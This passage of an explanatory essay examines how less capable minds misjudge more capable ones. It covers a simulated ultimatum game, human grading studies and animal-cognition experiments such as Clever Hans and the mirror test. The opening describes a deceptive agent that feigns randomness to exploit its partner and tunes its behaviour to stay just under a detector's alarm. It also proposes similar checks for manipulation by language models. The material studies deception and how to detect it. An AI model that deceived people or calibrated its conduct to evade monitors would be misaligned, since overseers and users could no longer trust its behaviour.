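A deeper sender can simulate all of this, and it pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a greedy sender would hardly ever make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and begins to accept everything. The sender then cuts its offers sharply and keeps them low. On average it kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on the type of sender.

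The receiver never catches on because it only compares the explanations it already has, without considering that the true one may not be among them. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular series of offers, so a run of low ones doesn't count against the theory that the sender is random. But the theory fits very badly. There are eleven possible offers from 0 to 1, and the chance that a random sender would offer 0.1 or less eleven times in a row is (2/11)^11, or about one in 140 million.

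Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two checks that ask whether any of its explanations fits well enough:

1. The receiver simulates many series of offers from each type of sender it knows, and compares how far a standard file-compression program can shrink them. A series with too many repeated offers shrinks more than a random one should.
2. It compares its total earnings with what it would have expected to earn from each type.

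If no type passes both checks, the receiver concludes that the sender is outside its model. It still doesn't know what the sender is thinking, but it refuses every offer from then on.

This punishes both players, but not equally. If the sender is offering 0.1, each refusal costs the receiver 0.1 and the sender 0.9. The threat works because the deeper sender can foresee the punishment. In the simulations, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

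A receiver that mistakes a random sender for a deceptive one can lose much of its expected earnings. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a receiver that accepts every offer can expect 6 units over the 12 rounds. If it raises a false alarm after round four, it gives up the remaining eight rounds, worth 4 units on average. Each refusal loses it an average of 0.5, five times the loss from refusing a sender that offers 0.1. Stricter checks caused more of these false alarms and reduced the receiver's earnings, while looser checks gave the deceiver more freedom to deceive. Alon and colleagues found no settings that were best against all the senders they tried, and some settings cut the receiver's earnings from one deceptive sender by more than half.

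The deeper sender also knows exactly how the checks work, so it can take as much as possible without triggering an alarm. The checks therefore limit the damage but don't end the deception. A receiver that kept its settings secret might do better, although a sender could learn something about them by playing repeatedly.

A player can also respond by playing safe instead of refusing to play. In a second game, one player's gain was the other's loss, and the simulated bluffer met an opponent deep enough to see through the bluff and take 2 units from it each round. Without the checks, the bluffer attributed its opponent's odd choices to chance and kept losing. With them, it stopped bluffing and switched to the move with the best worst case, and both players ended up with no gain or loss. To choose that move, a player must know the payoffs but doesn't need a model of its opponent.

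Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar check on a language model's output might catch attempts to manipulate its users. In the ultimatum game, however, the receiver can simulate exactly how each familiar type of sender would behave and count its own earnings. It is much harder to predict what an honest adviser would say over the next thousand sentences, or how much a user should have gained from them.

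The receiver can't tell from a failed expectation what kind of mind it has met. In this model, a sender simpler than the receiver assumes would also set off the alarm, and so might an ordinary sender whose habits the receiver had slightly wrong. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive receiver to a paranoid person. The check on earnings can even go off when earnings are too high, and the receiver would then start refusing offers from an unusually generous sender.

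## Experiments on people judging more and less able people

The receiver in Alon and colleagues' game could recognise only two types of sender, because its programmers gave it no others. Psychologists can't look up a real person's limits in a program, so they measure them by asking people to judge others whose ability has already been tested. People generally seem to underestimate those who are better than they are at a task and overestimate those who are worse. The evidence for overestimation is stronger.

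### Marking other people's grammar

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 students at Cornell University a grammar test. Each of the 20 questions had a sentence with one part underlined, and students decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. The average score was 13.3. The weakest quarter averaged 9.2 and the strongest quarter 16.4.

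Four to six weeks later, the 17 students in the weakest quarter and 19 from the strongest came back. Each got five tests completed by other people, with the same average and spread of scores as the whole set, and estimated how many questions each test-taker had answered correctly. The weak students were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong ones by about 1.8. Kruger and Dunning also calculated the correlation between each student's estimates and the real scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. It averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones.

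The weak students could therefore tell better work from worse to some extent, even though most of the tests they marked were better than their own. With so few judges, the evidence for a difference between the groups is not very strong. If both groups were equally good at marking, a gap as large as the one between 0.37 and 0.66 would still occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty.

The comparison between weak and strong students is also hard to interpret, because the weak students mostly judged tests better than their own and the strong students mostly judged worse ones. The average test scored about four questions higher than a weak student's and about three lower than a strong student's. If judging someone more able is harder for everyone, the weak students would have done worse even if they were equally good judges. To separate the two explanations, the same judges have to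 assess people both more and less able than themselves.

### Spotting the worst and missing the best

Dunning later ran experiments closer to this, which he described in SmartPlanet's interview *Q&A*. People took a test of logical reasoning and then estimated the scores of other test-takers, who ranged from very poor to perfect. Nearly everyone could tell when someone had got about 4 out of 20, but they thought that someone with a perfect 20 had got only 12 or 13. They agreed about who had done worst but not about who had done best. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference, so they probably weren't just being careless.

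These are round figures from a conversation, and Dunning doesn't say how many people took part. Part of the effect may also come from the scale. Nobody can overestimate a perfect score, so any uncertainty about it lowers the average guess. But if people were guessing towards the middle of the scale, they would also have overestimated the score of 4, and according to Dunning they didn't.

Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, reviews this research and calls the general problem that of the "flawed evaluator". Most people who judge expertise have flawed expertise themselves, so they miss their own incompetence and fail to recognise genius in others. He warns that asking more people may not help, because a crowd can go wrong when too few of its members can identify the best idea. If each member of a committee has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the better of two proposals, and they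 vote independently, a committee of three will choose it by majority vote 35 per cent of the time, and a committee of 101 only about 2 per cent.

Dunning's favourite example of unrecognised genius is Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which flopped when it came out and topped the British Film Institute's poll of the greatest films about fifty years later. He thinks people at first mistook its innovations for oddness, much as the Blub programmer mistook the best features of Lisp for clutter. The example is weaker evidence than the test papers, because a film has no answer key and tastes may have changed. Dunning also points out that nobody knows how many works of genius are never reconsidered.

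### Why a better answer looks like a mistake

Dunning's explanation is that people mark other people's answers by comparing them with their own. A judge who thinks his own answer is right will conclude that anyone who gives a different one is wrong.

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, uses a financial question to show how people can mistake a correct answer for a wrong one. If someone invests £100 at 5 per cent interest, compounded every year, how much will there be after 20 years? The correct answer is £265, because each year's interest also earns interest. Some people think the money grows by £5 every year, so they answer £200 and are quite confident. If they were marking someone else's answer of £265, they would probably mark it wrong.

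Suppose a judge marks a good examinee's test using his own answers as the key. The test has 20 questions with five options each, and the judge got 12 right.

1. A perfect paper agrees with his on the 12 questions he got right and on no others, so he gives it 12.
2. A paper with 4 right answers will agree with his on about 2.4 of those. He and the other person will both be wrong on about 6.4 questions, and if they choose among the four wrong options at random, they will agree on a quarter of these, or 1.6. He gives the paper 4, which is exactly what it deserves.
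3. A paper identical to his own gets 20.

The first two marks are close to the ones Dunning describes. The second would be somewhat higher if some questions were easier than others, because the two people would then tend to get the same ones right. The third mark may explain why judges disagree about who is best, since a judge who marks this way gives the highest score to whoever thinks most like him. Real judges are less rigid, because they are unsure of some of their answers and may change their minds when they see a better one. Researchers have found a similar weakness in AI judges that cannot answer the questions they grade.

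If people mark badly because they don't know the answers, teaching them the subject should make them better at marking. Kruger and Dunning tested this with 140 students and ten logic problems. The weakest quarter got an average of 0.3 problems right but thought they had got 5.5. Half of all the students then studied a short guide to solving such problems, and everyone marked each of their own original answers right or wrong. Among the weakest students, those who had studied the guide marked an average of 9.3 of the ten correctly, and the others only 3.5.

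The students were marking their own work, but they would have needed the same knowledge to mark anyone else's. Tossing a coin would have got five right on average, and the untrained students did worse. People who know nothing about a question should do about as well as the coin, so doing worse requires a rule that leads them to the wrong answer. When Dunning and a colleague reanalysed the results, they found that students who got almost everything wrong had been about as systematic as those who got almost everything right.

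The explanation applies only where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as finding it. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argues that this is true in many areas, including grammar and logic. It is not true of Boggle, a puzzle he also used in his research, in which players look for words in a grid of letters. A player who has missed "knife" can see it as soon as another player points to it, so a weak player should have little trouble recognising a strong one.

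To underestimate someone more able, a judge must also have an answer of his own. Dunning notes that most people know too little about rocket engines to imagine they could build one, but many football fans think they could manage their team better than the manager does. If he is right, people are most likely to make this mistake in subjects they know a little about.

People with no answer of their own tend to make the opposite mistake and accept false claims. In a talk printed in Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Dunning describes showing some people a scientific headline, such as one stating that fat contains more calories than pure alcohol, and showing others its reverse. If people had no bias towards belief, the shares who accepted each version would average 50 per cent, but the average is usually well above that. People who know more science are somewhat better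 at recognising true headlines, but their main advantage is in rejecting false ones.

This helps to explain why the guru's reader and the Blub programmer erred in different directions. The programmer used his own way of doing things as a standard, while the reader had no view of his own to compare with the guru's.

### Judging intelligence from a short video

Judges often have to form an impression of someone's general intelligence after a brief meeting, without a test paper to mark. Their own ability seems to matter less in these cases.

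*Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Christoph Heine and colleagues in Germany showed 198 people one-minute videos of 50 others. The people in the videos read out a weather report, talked about something they had recently enjoyed, explained the word "symmetry" or acted in a short role-play. The judges rated each person's intelligence on a five-point scale. Both the judges and the people in the videos took the same three tests of cognitive ability.

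More intelligent judges were slightly more accurate, as were judges who were better at reading emotions or more satisfied with their lives. Empathy and gender made no difference. *The good judge of intelligence*, a summary with the same title as Heine and colleagues' paper, reports no correlation above 0.23 between a judge's characteristics and accuracy. A correlation of 0.23 means that the characteristic accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

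Hedrih reports no separate results for people above and below the judge's own level. More intelligent judges have more people below them, so if everyone finds it easier to judge people below their own level, these judges had an easier set of videos. They could have scored higher overall without being any better at judging the people above them.

The advantage may also have little to do with judging intelligence in particular. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2010) combined 38 samples, totalling 2,988 people, to test whether intelligent people are better at reading strangers from photographs, recordings and videos. Most of the judgements were about states such as emotions and intentions, and the average correlation between intelligence and accuracy was 0.19. So intelligent people may be slightly better at reading others, whatever they are asked to judge.

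Heine's accurate judges relied on how clearly people spoke, and on the content and vocabulary of what they said. A judge can notice that someone speaks clearly without being able to follow an argument as well as the speaker can, so people can use clarity to judge those more able than themselves. Clarity is not a very reliable sign, though, because people can speak more or less clearly than their intelligence would suggest.

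People may learn little about one another's intelligence from ordinary conversation. In *Intelligence is an illusion*, 161 students at Oregon State University met in groups for five minutes and rated one another's intelligence. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the results of three intelligence tests, which could easily have been chance. Longer acquaintance seems to help a little. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a correlation of 0.29 between people's measured intelligence and their acquaintances' ratings of it, almost as high as the 0.32 for people's ratings of themselves.

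### The curse of knowledge

More able judges have an advantage when they can see a less able person's work. Dunning describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then each reviewed a recording of their work with an instructor. On average, the students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92 per cent of the glove mistakes that their instructors noticed, but only 15 per cent of the swab mistakes.

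A good judge can sometimes work out the reason for a mistake as well as notice it. When schoolchildren subtract 17 from 33, many of them answer 24 because they follow a rule of taking the smaller digit in each column from the larger. A teacher who realises this can predict that the same children will answer 36 when they subtract 28 from 52.

Able people do worse when they have to guess what others know without seeing their work. The strongest students in the grammar experiment knew almost exactly how many questions they had answered correctly, estimating 16.9 on average when the actual average was 16.4. But they thought they ranked at about the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th. Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students had overestimated everyone else because they found the questions easy and assumed other people did too.

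The strong students' mistake was fairly easy to correct. After marking the five tests, they raised their estimate of their rank to about the 80th percentile. The weak students had also seen five tests, most of them better than their own, and should have lowered their estimate, but seeing better work would help them only if they could tell it was better. Their estimate instead rose from the 61st percentile to the 65th, a change small enough to be chance.

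Less able people also overestimate others. Dunning reports that across several studies, both the best and the worst performers overestimated the average score, the best by 26 per cent. He and his colleagues calculated that if each group had known the true average, the best performers would have ranked themselves about 6 percentile points higher and the worst performers about 5, which suggests that both groups made much the same mistake about others.

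Experiments in which the researchers decide who knows what give better evidence that knowledge itself causes the mistake. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychology doctoral student at Stanford, asked some students to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while others tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half of the songs, but listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and could not imagine what the taps sounded like without it. They had no more musical ability than the listeners, so the curse of knowledge doesn't require a gap in ability.

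A year earlier, Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber had found the same mistake in an experiment with money at stake. One group predicted companies' earnings from past records. Another group learned the actual earnings and then estimated the first group's predictions. Their estimates were too close to the actual figures, even though they could earn more by ignoring what they knew. When this second group traded in a market where profits depended on the first group's predictions, the error fell by about half.

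Pamela Hinds's *The Curse of Expertise* (1999) reports the mobile phone experiment that Epley describes, in which experienced users badly underestimated how long novices would need. Hinds also found that people with intermediate experience predicted the novices' times better than the experts did, and that the experts resisted the techniques she tried for reducing their error.

An expert is best at finding the mistakes in a beginner's work, but someone who was recently a beginner may be better at predicting how long a task will take the beginner or which instructions will be confusing.

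### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning's paper is famous for finding that, on many tests, the people who do worst overestimate themselves most. This pattern is now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Kruger and Dunning think the ignorance that causes these people's mistakes also stops them from noticing those mistakes. Critics reply that the pattern is mostly a statistical artifact. If they are right, the findings about judging other people might be unreliable too.

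In Kruger and Dunning's grammar experiment, the weakest quarter overestimated their rank by 50 percentile points, and the strongest quarter underestimated theirs by 19. A similar result would appear if everyone, whatever their ability, thought they were at the 65th percentile. The weakest quarter, who are really at about the 12th or 13th percentile, would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points. The strongest quarter, at about the 87th or 88th, would underestimate themselves by more than 20. Gaze (2023) produced the same pattern by giving random scores to 1,154 fictional people. He concludes that Kruger and Dunning showed only that most people think they are better than average.

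Luck also affects the results. Some people end up in the lowest group because they had a bad day, so an accurate estimate of their usual ability looks inflated. Dunning replies that the pattern remains when researchers allow for this. One study sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, compared their estimates with their results in a new exam, and found a weaker version of the pattern. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, answer that the pattern will appear whenever people's estimates are only loosely related to their ability. The pattern doesn't show why the estimates are poor, or that the least able have any special lack of insight.

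Both sides cite a study in which more than 3,500 people took a logic quiz and a similar number took a grammar quiz. A statistical model fitted the results best when it assumed that weak performers were worse at telling whether their answers were right. Dunning takes this as support for the double burden. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that the assumption improved the fit only slightly and made no visible difference when the researchers plotted the results by quartile.

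*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) then tested the double burden more directly. Participants did 48 visual puzzles that measured their skill, and 90 more in which they also rated their confidence in each answer. For the 151 usable sets of results, the researchers calculated how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Weak performers were less confident than strong performers. Their confidence was also less informative, but only because they had less information about the puzzles, and they used what they had equally well. These differences in insight did not cause the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

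These results count heavily against the double burden as an explanation of why people overrate themselves, but they weaken the findings about judging others much less. The weak students who marked the grammar tests were wrong about other people's scores, so bad luck on a student's own test could not make his marking look worse than it was. Bad luck could only have put some good markers into the weak group, which would have made the difference between the groups smaller. The experiment's real weaknesses are that it was small and that the weak students were mostly judging people better at grammar than themselves.

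Critics and defenders also agree that people who are worse at a task have less information about which answers are right. This is the most important point for judging others, because people with less information will mark others' answers less accurately, however able they think they are.

The dispute affects Dunning's explanation of why people fail to recognize the best performers. He describes judges who reject a better answer because they are sure of their own, but McIntosh and colleagues found that weak performers were less sure than strong ones. A weak judge who knows he is guessing has reason to think a different answer may be right. The explanation is therefore most plausible when people hold a definite mistaken belief, like the one about compound interest. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that such beliefs can cause genuine overconfidence.

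The statistical argument is even less of a problem for the curse of knowledge, because Newton compared tappers' predictions with what listeners did and didn't need to sort anyone by ability. But the strong grammar students' low estimates of their own rank are poor evidence that able people overrate others, because the statistical argument predicts the same low estimates. Better evidence is that these estimates rose after the students marked other people's tests, which shouldn't have happened if they had already judged the others correctly.

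### Larger gaps

The differences in ability were small in all these experiments. Even the weakest grammar students got almost half of the questions right, and the strongest missed three or four. They were at the same university and had the same kind of mind. The gaps between humans and other species, or between people and some machines, can be far larger, and the minds may work in different ways. None of these experiments shows how quickly people's judgement gets worse as the gap widens.

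The researchers also knew the right answers. Kruger and Dunning took their grammar questions from a guide to a teachers' exam, so they could tell which judges were mistaken. Someone judging a mind more capable than any available expert may have no answers to check against. The cues that helped Heine's judges may also not work for other kinds of mind. A chimpanzee can't explain what symmetry is, and a machine that has learned from human writing may explain it well whether or not it can do much else.

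## Experiments on animal minds

People have made serious mistakes about animals, both overestimating and underestimating them, even though animals can't do most of what people can. In Kruger and Dunning's study, students who were good at grammar marked weaker students' papers quite well, but they knew what the test-takers were trying to do. Someone watching a horse has to work out what it notices, what it wants and what its body allows it to do, and being better than the horse at arithmetic doesn't help with any of these.

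### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to add, read, spell and know the calendar. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. Von Osten believed the horse's abilities were real, and when the psychologist Carl Stumpf and other experts looked for the usual trainers' tricks in 1904, they found none.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he and his fellow psychologist Carl Stumpf then tested the horse. Pfungst asked the same kinds of question under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

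| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the 56 tests in which he could still see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't.

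Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. Hans started tapping when a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up very slightly at the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements deliberately. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note, even though no one had asked a question.

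The questioners did not know that their own movements were cueing the horse. In his laboratory, Pfungst took the part of the horse and tapped with his hand while 25 people each concentrated on a number. When he reached the number, all but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and none of them realised what he was looking for.

People had also found signs of thought in the way Hans tapped. He tapped faster when the answer was a large number because questioners leaned further forward for large numbers, but many took the faster tapping for intelligence. Sometimes, when the questioner's head moved slightly late, he began an extra tap and drew his hoof back, as if he had caught himself making a mistake. The observers were interpreting the horse as they would a person, and a person who hesitated like that would have had second thoughts.

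A correct answer is evidence of an ability only if the examinee had no easier way to get it. Von Osten's visitors credited his horse Hans with arithmetic and didn't notice that he was getting the answers by reading people's movements. They were far better at arithmetic than Hans, but this didn't help them recognize his actual skill. Pfungst reports that people who didn't know about the signals he gave Hans never saw them, however closely they watched Pfungst, although Hans could respond to them from more than three metres away.

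### Morgan's Canon

In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a founder of the experimental study of animal minds, wrote that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Psychologists now call this rule Morgan's Canon. Suppose a dog opens a gate by lifting the latch with its nose. The dog may understand how latches work, but it may also have hit the latch by accident and learned to repeat what worked. Because the second explanation requires only a lower faculty, an observer following the rule would not credit the dog with understanding.

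Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* shows that researchers have used the rule in several ways. Many behaviourists, who wanted to explain behaviour without mentioning minds, treated it as a ban on attributing thoughts to animals. Morgan never meant this, since he accepted explanations that appealed to higher mental processes when there was evidence for them. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, agrees that people have often misread Morgan.

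A more common version accepts the lower explanation by default unless the evidence rules it out. For instance, the philosopher Peter Carruthers concluded that animals probably can't think about their own thoughts, because simpler processes could explain the experimental results that seemed to show otherwise. Fitzpatrick objects that if the results fit both explanations equally well, they give no reason to believe either. Someone worried about overestimating animals can suspend judgement. Always choosing the lower explanation reduces that risk but makes underestimating them more likely.

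An explanation can be simple in more than one way, so a lower explanation may not be simpler overall, though defenders of this default often say it is. Morgan thought it was usually simpler to explain an animal's behaviour as one would a person's. If people and chimpanzees solve a problem in the same way, it may be simplest to suppose that both inherited one sophisticated ability from a common ancestor, rather than that each evolved a different mechanism. And explaining the dog's success by trial and error may require many assumptions about its past.

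Another defence is that sophisticated abilities are rare in nature, so any particular animal probably lacks them. Fitzpatrick accepts this for some animals, such as fruit flies, whose brains are probably too small for them to think about their own thoughts. But he says the same reasoning is much weaker for chimpanzees, because they are closely related to humans, who have this ability.

Some researchers use the Canon more cautiously. They accept a higher explanation only after eliminating the lower ones, but they don't accept a lower one by default. One of them, M. Rosalyn Karin-D'Arcy, argues that having to eliminate lower explanations makes psychologists design better experiments. It probably does, and Pfungst's experiments are a good example. Fitzpatrick replies that psychologists should have to justify lower explanations too. For decades they assumed that simple conditioning explained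 everything animals do, and hardly anyone made them prove it.

Fitzpatrick also points to the zoologist Karl von Frisch, who discovered that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. The work took decades, and throughout that time a lower explanation was available, namely that bees follow the scent of those returning with food. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would not have made the discovery if he had settled for the lower explanation at the start.

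Fitzpatrick would replace the Canon with a principle he calls evidentialism, under which nobody should accept an explanation of an animal's behaviour unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether those involve higher or lower mental processes. The evidence includes the animal's behaviour and what is known about its brain, relatives and way of life. People following this principle in 1904 would have looked for a test on which Hans would behave differently if he could add than if he was reading movements. Pfungst found one by keeping the answer from the questioner.

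This seems the better rule for a scientist who can wait, but it is less useful to someone who has to act before the evidence is in, such as a zookeeper deciding whether an animal needs company. The keeper also has to consider which mistake would do more harm. Philosophers haven't abandoned the Canon. Hayley Clatterbuck and Elliott Sober defend it in a 2025 work, *Lloyd Morgan's good argument for his canon*, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recommends.

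The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that fear of anthropomorphism had led scientists into the opposite error, which he named "anthropodenial" in 1999. He meant refusing, before looking at the evidence, to recognise traits that people and animals share. If two chimpanzees fight and then kiss, a scientist who insists on calling this "post-conflict mouth-to-mouth contact" is also making an assumption, namely that the kiss is unlike a human one. De Waal thought that this assumption was harder to justify for species more closely related to ours.

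### Gibbons and their hands

Animals can also fail tests for reasons that have little to do with their minds. Gibbons, which are small apes, did badly on tests that chimpanzees and some monkeys passed, such as raking in a banana with a stick, and came to be seen as backward. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* retells de Waal's account of how Benjamin Beck came to doubt this. Gibbons have long, hooklike hands that are good for swinging from branches but poor at picking up a thin object from a flat surface.

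In 1967 Beck gave four gibbons a series of problems that required pulling strings to get food. He placed the strings where a gibbon could easily grasp them, rather than on the floor, and the gibbons did well. Raising the strings is unlikely to have made the gibbons more intelligent, so failures with strings on the floor are weak evidence about their intelligence.

Beck's result doesn't explain every earlier failure, because pulling a string is a different task from using a stick. Cunningham, Anderson and Mootnick later came closer to the original experiment in *Object manipulation to obtain a food reward in hoolock gibbons, Bunopithecus hoolock*, where they gave gibbons a rake-like tool that could be pulled to bring in food. The gibbons succeeded in less than 90 seconds the first time they saw the tool, without training. This was still easier than the stick test, since they didn't have to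 position the rake behind the food.

An animal may also fail a test because it isn't trying. In 1932 researchers let a gibbon watch them hide food under one of two cups, then made it wait before choosing. It was right 89 per cent of the time with no delay and 66 per cent of the time after two minutes, but by then the researchers could hardly get it to respond. Thirty years later Gershon Berkson found out which of 15 foods each of four gibbons liked best, then gave them a similar test. After a delay of 20 seconds, the gibbons chose correctly 80 per cent of the time when the reward was raisins and less than half the time when it was celery. Guessing would have been right half the time, so a researcher who used only celery might have concluded that gibbons forget where food is within 20 seconds.

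Liebal (2012) notes that unsuitable equipment, poor motivation and very small samples have affected many studies of gibbons. Because of these problems, many of the gibbons' low scores don't establish an upper limit on their abilities, though this doesn't mean that gibbons are as capable as chimpanzees.

Animals sometimes have a reason to hide what they know. De Waal and his colleagues buried grapefruit on an island where a colony of chimpanzees spent the day. Some of the chimpanzees walked past a few grapefruit that were not quite covered by sand, and the researchers assumed that none of them had noticed the fruit. Later, while the others slept, a low-ranking male went back and dug it up. De Waal believed that the male had seen the fruit the first time and kept quiet because higher-ranking chimpanzees would have taken it. This is one anecdote, and nobody can be sure what the chimpanzee noticed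 or when. But a researcher who always assumes that an animal that doesn't react hasn't noticed would never discover one that was hiding what it knew.

### Elephants and the mirror

Psychologists have used mirrors to test whether animals recognise themselves since Gordon Gallup tried this with chimpanzees in 1970. In the mark test, a researcher puts a mark on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. If the animal touches the mark after looking in the mirror, that suggests it recognises the reflection as its own.

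Two Asian elephants failed the mirror self-recognition test in the 1980s. The mirror was fairly small and well out of reach of their trunks. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, suspected that elephants needed a bigger mirror that they could touch. They built one 244 centimetres square, strong enough to withstand an elephant, and put it in a yard at the Bronx Zoo.

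The three elephants there, Happy, Maxine and Patty, never treated their reflections as other elephants. Maxine and Patty tried to look over and behind the mirror. All three brought food to eat in front of it and made repeated movements there that they didn't make elsewhere. Maxine used her trunk to pull her ear slowly towards the glass.

The researchers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other, using face paint as similar as possible in feel and smell. On the first day, Happy touched her head 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, always on or near the visible cross. If each touch had been equally likely to land on either side, all 12 would have landed on that side about once in 4,000 times. However, the touches came in quick succession, and an elephant that has touched one spot is likely to touch it again,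 so the result is less conclusive than it would be if the touches were independent.

Maxine and Patty didn't touch their marks. Happy didn't touch hers again, either on two more days of marking or when the researchers marked all three elephants again two months later. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that the elephants lost interest. Elephants throw dust and mud over themselves, so a small spot of paint may not matter to them. In some studies, fewer than half of chimpanzees pass the mark test.

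These explanations are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute. If passing shows that elephants recognise themselves and failing shows only that they don't care about paint, no result could count against it. The experiment is better evidence that the earlier failure was uninformative than that elephants in general recognise themselves. One success out of three is also very weak evidence.

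International Business Times UK's *Asian elephants are aware of their own bodies* reports a test that doesn't depend on whether an elephant cares about paint. An elephant stood on a mat and had to hand a researcher a stick that was tied to it. To pass the stick, she had to realise that her own body was in the way and step off the mat. Elephants generally did so, which is evidence that they understand something about their own bodies, though not that they would recognise themselves in a mirror.

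Elephants have had trouble with other tests designed for apes. They seldom use sticks to reach food, perhaps because an elephant holding a stick in its trunk can't also use the trunk to smell and feel for the food. In 2011 researchers in Washington reported that a young elephant called Kandula ignored the sticks they gave him but rolled a large block under some hanging fruit and stood on the block to reach it.

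### The fish that passed

Researchers can change a test to suit an animal until the animal passes, and critics may then ask whether the new version still measures the same thing. This has happened with the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues in Japan injected a brown mark under the throat skin of four wrasse. Fish have no hands, so the researchers watched for scraping, which is how wrasse try to get rid of parasites. After seeing themselves in a mirror, three of the four scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank. They didn't when the mark was transparent or when there was no mirror.

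In a larger set of results published in 2022, 17 of 18 wrasse with brown marks passed the mirror test, but none with blue or green marks did. Brown marks look like parasites, so a fish has reason to care about them. If the researchers had used only blue marks, they would have concluded that wrasse can't recognise themselves.

Kohda and colleagues pointed out that either fish have the self-awareness that psychologists had attributed to apes that passed the mirror test, or passing doesn't show self-awareness, in which case the evidence from apes is weaker too. Gallup rejected the first option. He suggested that the injected mark might irritate the fish, or that a wrasse might mistake its reflection for another fish with a parasite. De Waal thought it was a mistake to divide animals into those that are self-aware and those that aren't. He proposed that self-awareness comes in degrees and that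 the wrasse has some, but less than an ape.

In 2023 Kohda's group tested whether wrasse mistake their reflection for another fish. They showed eight wrasse photographs of themselves with a mark on the throat, and six scraped their own throats. The wrasse did not scrape after seeing photographs of a familiar fish with the same mark, or of themselves without one. So wrasse can probably connect an image of their body with the body itself.

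Concluding that animals that pass the mirror test think about themselves as people do requires a further inference. Critics reasonably distrust that inference for fish, but it is the same inference for chimpanzees. A psychologist may still be more confident about chimpanzees because of their brains, their kinship with people and their behaviour in other experiments. Fitzpatrick's principle allows all of this as evidence, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that other evidence, and the mirror test adds less than its reputation suggests.

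### Ayumu's memory

A chimpanzee seemed to do better than people on at least one task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, of Kyoto University, reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and white squares then covered them. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered.

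When the numerals stayed visible for about two thirds of a second, both Ayumu and university students got about 80 per cent of the trials right. When the researchers cut the time to about a fifth of a second, which is too short to look around the screen, the students' score fell to about 40 per cent, while Ayumu's stayed at about 80. Five squares can be ordered in 120 ways, so guessing would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

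In *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, de Waal describes watching Ayumu at a computer in a small cubicle that the chimpanzees could enter and leave whenever they liked. An animal would play only if it wanted to, which avoids the problem Berkson found with celery.

But Ayumu had practised a great deal, and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practised the task became as accurate as Ayumu. Two people are enough to show that humans can do it, so the original comparison doesn't establish whether chimpanzees have better or worse memories of this kind than people. Ayumu was also a single animal, and his mother, Ai, did less well. To compare the species, researchers would have to give many chimpanzees and many people the same amount of practice.

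### Comparing like with like

Critics quickly noticed that the comparison between Ayumu and the students was unfair to the students. Researchers have often overlooked the same sort of unfairness when it counts against animals. The University of Sussex's *Revealing animal strengths* describes the work of the psychologist David Leavens and his colleagues, who argue that many published comparisons between apes and children are biased against the apes. The apes typically live in institutions, while the children grow up with their families. Researchers hardly ever give both groups the same task in exactly the same way. A human always gives the test, so only the children are tested by a member of their own species.

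If children understand pointing better than apes do but were also raised differently, researchers can't tell whether species or upbringing is responsible. They can't raise children in a laboratory to find out, but they can compare apes with different upbringings. When Heidi Lyn and colleagues did this in 2010, apes that had grown up in close contact with people understood pointing much better than apes raised in the usual way. At least part of the difference between apes and children may therefore come from experience.

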